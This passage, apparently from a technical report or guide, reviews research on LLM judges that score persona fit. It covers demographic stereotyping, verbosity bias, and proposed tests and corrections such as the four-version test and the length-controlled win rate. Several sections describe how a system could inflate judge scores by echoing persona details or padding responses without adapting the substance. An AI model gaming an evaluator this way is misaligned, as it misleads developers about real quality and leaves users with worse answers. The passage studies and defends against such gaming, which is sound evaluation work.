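Among single attributes, the loss was largest for Black raters, at 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one point further from the group's real ratings. Combining attributes did not fix this, and the largest loss in the study, 0.087, came from the profile of a Black woman on offensiveness. Larger models generally matched people's ratings better, but they gained no more from a profile than smaller models did.

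The profiles seem to have moved the models' ratings towards stereotypes. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, Black raters found the texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but their profile raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but their profile raised the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found the emails less polite than average, but their profile raised the models' politeness ratings.

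Even an improvement in fit can be misleading. The models initially rated politeness too low, so almost any increase brought their ratings closer to people's. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the described group differed from everyone else.

These were open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, but a stronger proprietary model also had trouble. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) compared three prompts for GPT-5.2: a plain one, one with a few rated examples and one with a demographic persona. On offensiveness, the persona prompt had the smallest average prediction error, but its estimate of the mean rating among people aged 50 and over was off by 28.4 percentage points, the largest error of the three.

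Supplying more attributes does not solve this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five small models and five rating tasks. Agreement with people usually peaked at one to three attributes, and the full set was never best. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographics at all, and adding race cut one model's weighted kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

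The exact peak is somewhat uncertain because eight attributes form 28 possible pairs but only one full set, so the best pair has many more chances to score well by luck. There is stronger evidence that the full set does harm, since it made most of the models significantly worse on toxicity. The researchers also could not identify good attributes from the human data alone, because the attributes that best predicted people's ratings were not reliably the ones that helped the models.

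None of these three studies measured how well a response suits a user, and demographics might sometimes matter more for that. A user's age is relevant to pension advice, for example. But o3 gained less than a point from demographics on PRISM, so the sensible default is to leave out any demographic fact that does not bear on the question.

### Past verdicts and the reasons for them

A user's earlier choices are more direct evidence of taste. The judge prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) lists earlier conversations, each with two responses and the one the user chose, before the new pair. On PRISM pairs that researchers had filtered to be difficult and to depend on personal taste, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B picked the response the user preferred 54.0% of the time with no user information, 54.2% with demographics and 57.1% with past choices. Accuracy rose to 61.6% when a model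 first turned the history into a persona and scoring criteria.

*PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this approach, and it adds the person's reasons. The researchers recruited 32 trained annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Each annotator gave 100 verdicts per task, choosing the first response, the second or neutral, while software logged their clicks and reading times. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud.

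For each annotator and task, 40 pairs supplied the examples and the other 60 formed the test set. The judge first received examples of the annotator's neutral and non-neutral verdicts and predicted whether the annotator would have any preference about the new pair. If it predicted a preference, it then received only non-neutral examples and predicted which response the annotator would choose. Four models did this with one, two, four or eight examples, with and without the reasons, and with and without the click data, which made 64 combinations.

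| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and click data | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, reasons and click data | 46.9% | 51.0% |

With three possible verdicts, random guessing would score 33%. Reasons helped on both tasks and click data hurt on both, perhaps because a long pause can mean interest, confusion or a break. Most of the benefit came from the first four examples. In a control, examples from other annotators gave worse results than the person's own, so seeing examples of the task does not fully explain the gain.

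The recommended version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight example verdicts and their reasons, beat the same model without examples by 9.9 points on harmlessness (58.1%) and 5.8 points on helpfulness (55.8%). These gains are probably slightly overstated, because He and colleagues chose this version from 64 based on results on the same test pairs.

The method also did not significantly beat a majority-class baseline, which always gives each person's most common answer. This matters less to a developer than it might seem, because a fixed answer cannot show which of two systems is better.

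It is less clear how much of individual taste the judge captured. On pairs where an annotator disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge matched the annotator about 36% of the time. A judge that always predicts the majority verdict would score zero on these pairs, as He and colleagues point out, but random guessing would score 33%. PersonaJudge therefore did only slightly better than chance on the cases where personal information should matter most.

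Some people were much harder to simulate than others. On helpfulness, the judge's average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66%. It was less accurate for people who chose neutral more often (a correlation of −0.89) and for people who disagreed with other annotators more often (−0.68). Both correlations were weaker on harmlessness. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, a tendency to choose neutral carried over from one to the other, but being easy to simulate did not. Accurately simulating a user on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the judge will do so on another.

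### Choosing what to supply

The gains in this table come from different judges and datasets, so they show rough sizes and not an exact ranking.

| Information | Cost | What it predicts | How it fails | When to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Very low; often already on file | Needs tied directly to the fact, but little about taste (gains of 0.2 to 0.9 points on PRISM) | Moves the judge towards a stereotype, with the worst effects on some minority groups | The fact has no direct bearing on the question |
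| Stated preferences | A few minutes per user | Whether a response follows rules the user thought to mention (1.8 points for o3) | Misses unstated tastes, and many requests are too general to separate two responses | Both responses meet the stated preferences, or none applies |
| Past verdicts | Several comparisons per user, plus more for testing | Tastes that recur in similar prompts (0.5 to 3.7 points on average) | Old choices may not apply to a new topic, and the judge has to guess the reason for each one | No past choice resembles the new case |
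| Past verdicts with reasons | The same comparisons plus an explanation of each, about five times as slow to collect as click data | The criteria behind the choices (4 to 5 points on average, up to 9.9) | People may rationalize after the fact, and users who are often neutral or unusual stay hard to predict | The reasons conflict, or the user is often neutral about such pairs |

For most projects, stated preferences are a good place to start if the questions are specific. Asking "Do you want the reasoning or just the answer?" will help the judge distinguish between more responses than asking "What do you value in an assistant?" Users may also welcome being asked. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, people were more favourable to systems that ask for their preferences than to systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

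If the judge still mispredicts too many of the user's verdicts, adding four to eight past choices, each with a one-sentence explanation, will probably help more than a longer profile. He and colleagues used spoken explanations, so it is unknown whether one written sentence works as well. The developer also has to keep some of each user's verdicts out of the prompt to test whether the extra information helped.

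## Testing whether the judge rewards repeated persona details

A judge that scores persona fit has to find evidence that the response suits the user. A phrase such as "as a night-shift nurse" is the easiest evidence to find because it repeats words from the persona. Adaptation is harder to detect. If a list of recipes leaves out everything that needs an oven, nothing in the list shows what was omitted. The judge has to imagine the generic response and then decide whether the difference helps this user.

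A system can therefore gain points by mentioning persona details without adapting the substance of its response. A developer who tunes the system on these scores would get more of these mentions and could mistake them for progress.

A response can also earn points by repeating mistakes in the persona. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues had a model infer user attributes from conversations and asked people to check them. Of the 1,225 attributes that the checkers doubted or rejected, 53.9% were overgeneralizations, such as inferring from one translation request that someone is learning French. A response that opens with "since you're learning French" would puzzle this user, but a judge given the same faulty persona would count it as a match.

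### How people and judges rate explicit mentions

The same study has the most direct evidence on mentions of persona details. The researchers took attributes of real users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and paired them with new prompts. Three annotators marked which attributes were relevant to each prompt. Five models then wrote personalized responses using only the attributes that most annotators had marked.

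The same three annotators compared each personalized response with a generic one, in random order, and gave a separate rating on the five-point scale for each relevant attribute. The 80 pairs had 367 relevant attributes in total, so the annotators gave 1,101 third-person ratings.

The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses equal to or worse than the generic ones. The average rating of 3.18 was slightly above neutral, but these are weak results for models that had been told which attributes mattered.

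All five judges gave higher average ratings than the human annotators. Llama 3.3 70B gave the highest, averaging 4.02, but its ratings also correlated best with the human ones, at 0.38, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. (According to the paper's text, the proprietary judges correlated best, but in its table Llama did.) A judge can therefore overrate personalization by most of a point and still rank responses about as well as any other judge. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

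To test whether mentions of persona attributes explained the inflated scores, the researchers had GPT-5.4 flag every response that explicitly mentioned a relevant attribute. They then compared each judge's ratings of the flagged responses with its ratings of the rest. Human annotators rated the flagged responses only 0.03 points higher, while several open-weight judges rated them significantly higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower.

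Responses that mention user details might really be better or worse than the others, so the human gap is the right baseline. Subtracting the human gap leaves about −0.10 for GPT-5.4 and −0.42 for Claude. Claude's penalty is also a bias, and it would lead a developer to underrate a system that mentions user details in a way people don't mind.

These gaps do not prove that the mentions caused the differences, because nobody added mentions to a response or removed them. Claude mentioned attributes in only 5% of the responses it wrote, so its own responses make up a large share of those without mentions. If Claude as a judge favours its own responses, that could account for part of the −0.39. The three annotators' average could also hide a split between people who like mentions and people who dislike them.

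Models that often mentioned attributes as writers also tended to reward mentions as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If this held generally, developers could screen candidate judges by counting the mentions in each model's writing. However, the correlation rests on just five models, whose two rankings are the same except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04, but 10 of the 120 possible orderings match or reverse a ranking at least this closely, so the exact p-value is 0.08.

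Judges may reward mentions of persona attributes partly because they treat more attributes as relevant than people do, so more mentions would count as appropriate. In the same study, annotators and models labeled whether an attribute should affect the response to a prompt. Each annotator labeled the attribute relevant in about 20% of 3,969 cases, while the models did so in 40 to 60%. The models agreed with one another more (an average kappa of 0.60) than with people (0.30). One untrained model, Qwen3-4B, labeled being creative as relevant to a question about how a mode differs from a scale in music.

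Language Interaction Lab's blog post about the study, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, gives the example of a chatbot that suggests a computer-themed holiday because the user once mentioned being a software developer. This response does more than echo the detail, because the detail changed the advice. It would count as over-personalization, and a judge that applies the same broad standard of relevance could reward it too.

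### Responses that only pretend to know the user

Spohn and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, in which no response could contain real personalization because the models received no information about a user. They took 100 prompts from UltraChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and had Qwen3.5-27B answer each one three times: once with no special instruction, once told to write as if it knew the user well, and once told to be warm. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, also answered each prompt with no special instruction.

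The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored every response for overall quality and for personalization. It scored personalization once with no user information, once with a randomly chosen profile of attributes, and once with a synthetic persona.

| Response | Quality | Personalization, no user information | Personalization, random profile | Personalization, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
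| 27B model, told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| 27B model, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| 0.8B model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

When the judge had no user information, the personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89 if the response pretended to know the user. Without a persona, the judge could only assess whether the response sounded personalized, so this score does not measure fit. The judge also rated the quality of these responses 1.6 points lower.

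A profile or persona made the judge much harder to fool. The pretence added only 0.61 points with the random profile and 0.97 with the persona, though the score with the persona stayed low. Any increase is still an error of some kind, because the writer knew nothing about the person in the profile. A real system knows the persona and can name the correct details, so its mentions would be harder to dismiss than these invented ones.

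The persona column contains unexplained averages of 0.81 and 0.68, which are impossible on the 1 to 10 scale the judge was supposed to use. Perhaps the persona prompt used a scale that started at 0, or failed ratings counted as 0. Spohn and colleagues report the change from 0.81 to 1.78 as a 120% increase, but a percentage means little when the bottom of the scale is unknown. It is safer to read the change as a rise of about one point and not to compare this column with the others.

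A warm tone and a larger model also raised these scores, as the other two rows show. With the random profile, a warm tone added 0.69 points, slightly more than false familiarity did. The smaller model's personalization scores were 16 to 30% lower than the larger model's, although neither model had any information about the user. Part of this difference may be fair, since a clear and correct answer suits almost anyone better than a poor one, but it is not personalization.

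The experiment used a single judge and reported no margins of error for these scores. It also did not test the parts of false familiarity separately. An instruction to act as if one knows the user could change a response's tone, length and amount of advice, as well as add mentions of persona details. To measure the effect of those mentions, a developer has to compare responses that differ only in whether they include them.

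### Which misuses of user details judges can detect

Judges that simply reward user details should be bad at noticing responses that use too many. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this and found a more complicated pattern. It has 403 scenarios, each with a synthetic conversation of about 27 turns that ends in a request. Each scenario has one response that uses the user's history correctly and one that contains a single planned error. The two responses are meant to match in style, completeness and factual accuracy, so that a judge can't pick the right one by its polish.

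The judge read the conversation and one response at a time, and classified the response as using the history properly, under-personalizing or over-personalizing. Two graduate students did the same for 100 of the scenarios. The table shows how often the students and four judges correctly identified each kind of error in those scenarios, and how often they flagged a correct response as wrong.

| Judge | Under-personalization found | Over-personalization found | False alarms |
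|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
| Students' average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |

The students were far better than the judges at noticing under-personalization. Kimi K2.5 found more of the over-personalized responses than the students did, but it also raised almost five times as many false alarms. GLM-5 is a fairer comparison because it raised far fewer false alarms. It found 24 of the 40 over-personalized responses, while the two students found 25 and 20. The best judges are therefore about as good as people at noticing over-personalization.

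The judges did best when the error was visible in the response itself. In one scenario, the user's car has broken down and she must collect her daughter from daycare at 5:30. The faulty response mentions the pickup, then suggests doing two or three things in parallel, which ignores the urgency. Across the benchmark, the three stronger judges flagged 86 to 93% of responses that acknowledged a constraint and then gave it too little weight. Even without the earlier conversation, the judges flagged 71% of these responses on average, because the advice conflicts with the constraint the response mentions.

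Complete omissions were much harder for the judges to catch. In another scenario, a user who has repeatedly mentioned her daughter's severe peanut allergy asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station. The faulty response recommends the station and never mentions the allergy. Across the benchmark, the three stronger judges caught only 50 to 66% of such omissions.

These results fit the idea that judges rely on visible evidence. They also suggest that echoing a persona detail without using it is most likely to succeed when the advice doesn't contradict the detail. Most judges will probably notice if a response calls the nurse a vegetarian and then offers her roast chicken, but a response that calls her a night-shift nurse and then gives her the same stretches as everyone else contains no such contradiction.

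Judges also confused the two kinds of error, labelling 26.6% of the under-personalized responses as over-personalized. Some of these responses also contained unplanned over-personalization, but excluding them only lowered the share to 21.1%. A developer who trusted these verdicts would reduce personalization where users need more.

Difficulty finding the relevant part of a long conversation seems to explain only a small share of the errors that judges miss. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the turns that contained the evidence, the share of errors found rose by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points across the four judges. When the judges saw only the highlighted turns, error detection hardly changed, but false alarms averaged 24.0%, compared with 12.5% when they had the full conversation with highlights. In a manual check of 50 of these false alarms, 78% came from the missing context. For example,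 a judge would treat a correct detail as invented because the turn that supported it was gone.

Leaving out the evidence itself had an even larger effect. In 50 scenarios, removing the turns that stated the user's current preference raised the false alarm rate from 12.4% to 67.6%. A judge should therefore see everything about the user that the system saw. Otherwise it will penalize correct mentions of facts missing from its prompt.

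The format of the judgement made the largest difference. When judges rated the two responses separately from 1 to 5, the correct response got the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs, and 35.9% were tied. When they compared the responses side by side, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time, and swapping the order changed few verdicts. Judges can probably tell which detail matters from the contrast between the responses. This is a good reason to use comparisons, but they may work less well outside the benchmark, where the two responses may not have matching styles. When a judge compares a personalized response with a generic one, the contrast can also draw attention to a persona detail that is repeated but not used.

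Asking the judge about specific errors can also help. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 score responses from 0 to 5 on five defined errors, including needless restatement of the user's preferences. Its scores agreed closely with those of two people who followed the same guidelines (weighted kappa of 0.87). As with other rubrics, this shows that the judge can apply a definition of a bad mention, but not that users share that definition.

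### When users welcome a mention

Research on over-personalization generally treats needless mentions as a fault. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,700 cases, divides over-personalization into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy, and finds it widespread in systems with a memory of the user. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on questions whose answers do not depend on the user, such as arithmetic problems. They report that profiles and memories worsened performance on irrelevant personalization by 45.9% on average. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, give statements like "I know you like X" as examples of over-personalization when they are too explicit.

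In much of this work, researchers decided in advance what counts as too much. The best evidence from users comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which participants brought their own ChatGPT queries and memories. For each query, a model wrote one response with access to the participant's memories and one without, and the participant chose between them. Quality checks left 821 judgements from 87 people.

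The more strongly the instructions encouraged personalization, the less people liked the responses. When the model was told to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the response with memories in 43.3% of judgements and the one without in 40.6%. When it was simply told to use relevant memories, they preferred the response with memories in 38.7% and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to bring in personal context whenever possible, the split was 34.6% with memories and 49.3% without. The remaining judgements were ties.

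Automatic judges chose the responses with memories much more often than the users did. On 291 pairs in which the user had a strong preference, a judge with access to the memories picked the user's preferred response 59.6% of the time, close to the majority-class baseline. A model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%. It used 12 features, including whether the response made unwarranted assumptions about the person.

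This study supports the suspicion that judges overvalue visible personalization, but it did not isolate the effect of mentioning personal details, because an instruction to use personal context whenever possible can change the advice as well as the wording. The researchers also showed each person the 15 pairs, out of 100, with the largest differences due to memory, so the results may not apply to responses in which memory plays a small part. When ten participants repeated their judgements three days later, they chose the same side only 68% of the time, so no judge could be expected to match their choices perfectly.

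Mentioning a persona detail sometimes does improve a response. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational companion, found that users valued recall when it connected an earlier experience to a later development. One participant described the companion remembering their new habit of going to a café after work and calling it a good change, a response that depended on the mention. But in the same study, one participant found that the companion treated an event from three days earlier as current.

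Practical tasks call for a different standard. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work generally welcomed personalization when it saved effort or added information relevant to the task. Mentioning a persona detail can do this by explaining a choice. If a response tells the nurse, "I left out baked dishes because you have no oven," she learns why the list is short and can correct the system if she now has one. The sentence "As a night-shift nurse, you'll love these" gives her no information she can check or use.

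A simple way to tell a useful mention of a persona detail from mere repetition is to delete it and ask what the user loses. The judge should reward the mention if the user loses an explanation, a warning, a chance to correct a mistake or a connection she cares about, but extra points are a bias if she loses nothing. Users should decide borderline cases, since some people enjoy being remembered and others find it intrusive.

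### The four-version test

To measure how much a judge rewards mentions of persona details, a developer can write four versions of each response. Two keep the substance of the generic response, and two adapt it to the user. Only one version in each pair includes such a mention. The table shows invented examples for the nurse's question about a sore back. The scores are also invented, and each is an average over all the prompts in the test.

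| Substance | Mention | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | No | "Try child's pose and a lying hamstring stretch before bed." | 5.0 |
| Generic | Yes | "As a night-shift nurse, try child's pose and a lying hamstring stretch before bed." | 6.2 |
| Adapted | No | "Try a standing back bend and a wall stretch, a minute each, between patients." | 6.4 |
| Adapted | Yes | "As a night-shift nurse, try a standing back bend and a wall stretch, a minute each, between patients." | 7.4 |

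Mentioning the persona adds 1.2 points to the generic response and 1.0 to the adapted one, for an average effect of 1.1 points. Adaptation adds 1.4 points without a mention and 1.2 with one, for an average effect of 1.3 points. This judge therefore gives an empty mention of the persona almost as much credit as advice the nurse can use at work.

A bias this large can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose system X adapts 70% of its responses and mentions a persona detail in 10%, while system Y adapts 40% and mentions a detail in 90%. Based on the average effects, the judge's mean score would be about 5.0 + 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 6.0 for X and about 5.0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 6.5 for Y. The developer would choose Y, although X adapts far more of its responses.

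The test works as follows:

1. Choose prompts for which a persona detail should change the answer. Avoid details that the generic response openly contradicts, because judges often catch those and the test would then underestimate the bias.
2. Write the generic and adapted responses without mentions. Then add the same short mention to both, in the same place, and change nothing else.
3. Ask someone to check that the mention adds no useful information and that the adapted version really suits the user better.
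4. Have the judge score each version separately, in random order, with the same persona and prompt as in the real evaluation.
5. Calculate both effects for each prompt, then average them and report the margin of error.
6. Have some users, or readers of the persona if no users are available, rate the same four versions. Subtract their mention effect from the judge's.

The last step shows whether the judge's preference for mentions is a bias. If users also gave responses with mentions 1.1 extra points, the judge would be predicting their ratings correctly. If users gave them only 0.2 extra points, the judge's bias would be 0.9 points. The developer can also subtract the users' adaptation effect from the judge's to see whether the judge gives users' real needs enough weight.

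A mention also makes the response longer, and some judges may reward the extra words. To check, the developer can add a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "For a sore lower back", to the versions without a mention. If the mention effect disappears, the judge was rewarding length.

The number of prompts needed depends on how much the mention effect varies across prompts. If its standard deviation is 2 points, 50 prompts give a margin of error of about 0.55 points, which is enough to detect an effect of 1.1 points but not one of 0.3. Reducing the margin to 0.3 points would take about 170 prompts.

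The two mention effects are worth reporting both separately and as an average. If a mention added 0.2 points to generic responses and 2 points to adapted ones, the judge would probably be missing adaptations unless the response mentioned the persona detail. Such a judge would underrate systems that adapt without saying so, even though it gives little credit for merely repeating persona details.

A developer who uses comparisons can learn the most by pairing the generic response that mentions the persona with the adapted response that doesn't. The judge should choose the adapted response whichever response comes first. The example's ratings of 6.2 and 6.4 suggest that this judge might choose it only slightly more than half the time, though a side-by-side comparison could make the difference clearer.

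It also helps to include some prompts for which no persona detail matters, such as converting 180 °C to Fahrenheit. These prompts need only two versions of the response, the plain answer and the same answer with a persona detail added. If the judge scores "As a night-shift nurse, you'll need 356 °F" higher than "You'll need 356 °F", it is rewarding over-personalization.

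## Measuring and controlling the effect of length

Adapting a response to a persona often makes it longer. If the nurse's recipe list explains how to cook each dish on two hobs, it will be longer than the generic list. A judge with verbosity bias would then give it a higher persona-fit score because of its length.

Length bias is harder to deal with than position bias because longer responses are often better. They may include a step or warning that the shorter response lacks, and some users want more detail. A developer therefore has to separate the judge's bias toward longer responses from how much the extra content helps the particular user.

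### Why longer responses tend to win

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling the length of a response was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings and 0.59 points in their rubric scores. The study compared responses to the same question evaluated by the same judge, and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared. In Zarei and colleagues' study of news summaries, the longer summary won about 74% of decided comparisons before the researchers controlled length, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

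Neither result proves a bias, since the longer answer may have included a dose or a finding that the shorter one left out. One way to check is to compare the judge with people. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful one. People tended to choose the longer conversation too. GPT-4 usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer one, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure based on this gap, where 0 means no difference, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

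*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a similar measure for judges that also see images. The measure is the judge's accuracy when the preferred answer is longer minus its accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter. A developer who has some users' verdicts can calculate this in minutes. In an invented example, a judge that is right 85% of the time when the user preferred the longer response and 60% when the user preferred the shorter one has a difference of +25 points.

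A positive difference can also come from sensible guessing. If 80% of users prefer the longer response, a judge that can't tell two responses apart will be right most often by picking the longer one, and its mistakes will then be about the other 20% of users. To find out whether length itself raises the score, the developer has to change the length and keep the content the same.

### Padding and truncation

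Suppose a response tells the nurse, "Lentil soup keeps for four days in the fridge." A padded version might read, "Lentil soup is one option to consider here, and when stored in the fridge it will generally keep for a period of about four days." It has nearly three times as many words and no new information. The filler should be neutral in tone, because warmth or polish could raise the score on their own.

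The opposite test truncates a complete response, so that the nurse gets one recipe instead of three. A judge that scores content should prefer the complete version, but so would a judge that always picks the longer response. The truncation test is therefore weak evidence without the padding test.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran both tests on five judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs of responses, each with a short version (64 words on average) and an expanded one (178 words) meant to add no facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the longer response won minus the share in which the shorter one won. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 detailed answers to about 40% of their length.

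The table shows the padding scores with three prompts: a plain one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a combined one that adds a rubric, with each comparison run in both orders. The last column shows how often the judge, given the plain prompt, preferred the complete answer to the truncated one.

| Judge | Padding, plain | Padding, step by step | Padding, combined | Complete answer preferred |
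|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 penalized filler but always detected incomplete answers, as a good judge should. But the evidence for the penalty is weak. A score of −0.12 means the shorter response won only six more pairs than the longer one, and the margin of error with 50 pairs can be as large as 0.28. The scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high to be due to chance.

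Claude's penalty also disappeared under the combined prompt, which moved its score to +0.14 and GPT-4o's to +0.28. The rubric in that prompt includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which a judge may readily see in a longer text, although step-by-step reasoning alone had almost the same effect on GPT-4o. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human labels on a general benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a judge both more accurate overall and more favourable to long responses, so developers should repeat the padding test after every prompt change.

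In 16 of the 50 pairs, the response meant to be an expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, counting the original as the longer response. A developer who builds such a test should count the words in each pair before using it.

Norman and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same five models. They calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for each of 21 judges, and no correlation exceeded 0.011. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011.

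These values are surprisingly small. With the benchmark's 2,391 pairs, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.02, and even a fair judge's scores would probably correlate somewhat with length, since longer answers are often better. The way the analysis combined the two orders of each pair may partly explain the small values. Norman and colleagues also limit the finding to the single prompt they used, and it is safer not to take it as evidence that judges now ignore padding.

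Telling the judge to ignore length may shift the bias to a different measure of length instead of removing it. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared simulated interviews under an instruction not to consider length. Longer interviews did slightly worse, but interviews with longer individual turns did better, and the effect of turn length was stronger. In scoring persona fit, the instruction also tells the judge to disregard a persona's stated preference for short answers, such as the nurse's.

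The padding test also needs a different target when the judge has a persona. An ideal general-purpose judge would score near zero on it or slightly below. The nurse would object to filler more than most people, so a score of zero with her persona would mean the judge scores long responses too high. The developer can run the test twice, with and without the line "Likes short answers". If the score hardly changes, the judge is not using that line.

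### The length-controlled win rate

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known statistical correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its scores were easy to manipulate by changing the prompt. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard responses when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

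Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both models' responses had the same length. They first fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

P(m beats b) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here m is the model under test and b is the baseline. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability, so z = 0 gives 50%. The number z is called the log-odds.

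- **Model term.** θ_m − θ_b is the general advantage of m over b.
- **Length term.** d is the length of m's response minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The function tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, because the first extra hundred words should matter more than the tenth. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict.
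- **Instruction term.** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows this difficulty to matter more for some models than for others.

The second step sets the length term to zero, keeps everything else, and averages the predictions over all instructions:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores exactly 50% against itself, and if m scores 60% against b, then b scores 40% against m.

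In an invented example, a prompt has average difficulty, so the instruction term is zero. The model term is 0.2, φ is 0.6, and the personalized response is one standard deviation longer than the generic one, so d / s is 1. The length term is 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.6 × 0.762 = 0.457. The raw prediction is logistic(0.2 + 0.457) = 65.9%, and the controlled one is logistic(0.2) = 55.0%. Roughly two thirds of the apparent advantage over 50% came from length.

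The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. The baseline's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. Claude 3 Opus, whose responses were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

The ranking of models also moved closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on users' votes. The Spearman correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The p-value for the improvement is 0.07, so the rise is likely but not certain to be real.

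The method can inflate the win rate of a system whose worse responses are also short. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, and the controlled win rate rose to 25.9%, although the raw one was 3.7%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the gain but still left a win rate of 12.2%. Something similar could happen by accident if a system writes brief, thin responses whenever it can't use the persona, because the correction would attribute some of its failures to length.

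Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. The first averages the win rate on prompts where the model's response is longer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, and it was also very easy to exploit by truncating responses. The second divides the win rate by a function of the lengths, and its correlation was 0.96.

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) already applies the length-controlled win rate to personalized responses. A developer who compares only one personalized system with one generic system has no leaderboard from which to estimate each prompt's difficulty, and so may have to drop the instruction term from the regression. The difference in length between the two systems' responses also has to vary enough across prompts. If every personalized response is about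 100 words longer than the generic one, no regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of fit.

For ratings, *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fits an ordinary linear regression with length as one of the predictors and subtracts length's contribution from the score. In an invented example, if each extra 100 words adds 0.5 points and the personalized responses are 80 words longer on average, the correction would reduce the personalization gain by 0.4 points.

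### When the user cares about length

All these corrections assume that length has no value of its own. This is a reasonable simplification for a benchmark that ranks models for the general public, but persona-fit scoring is supposed to reward a system for giving each user the right amount of detail.

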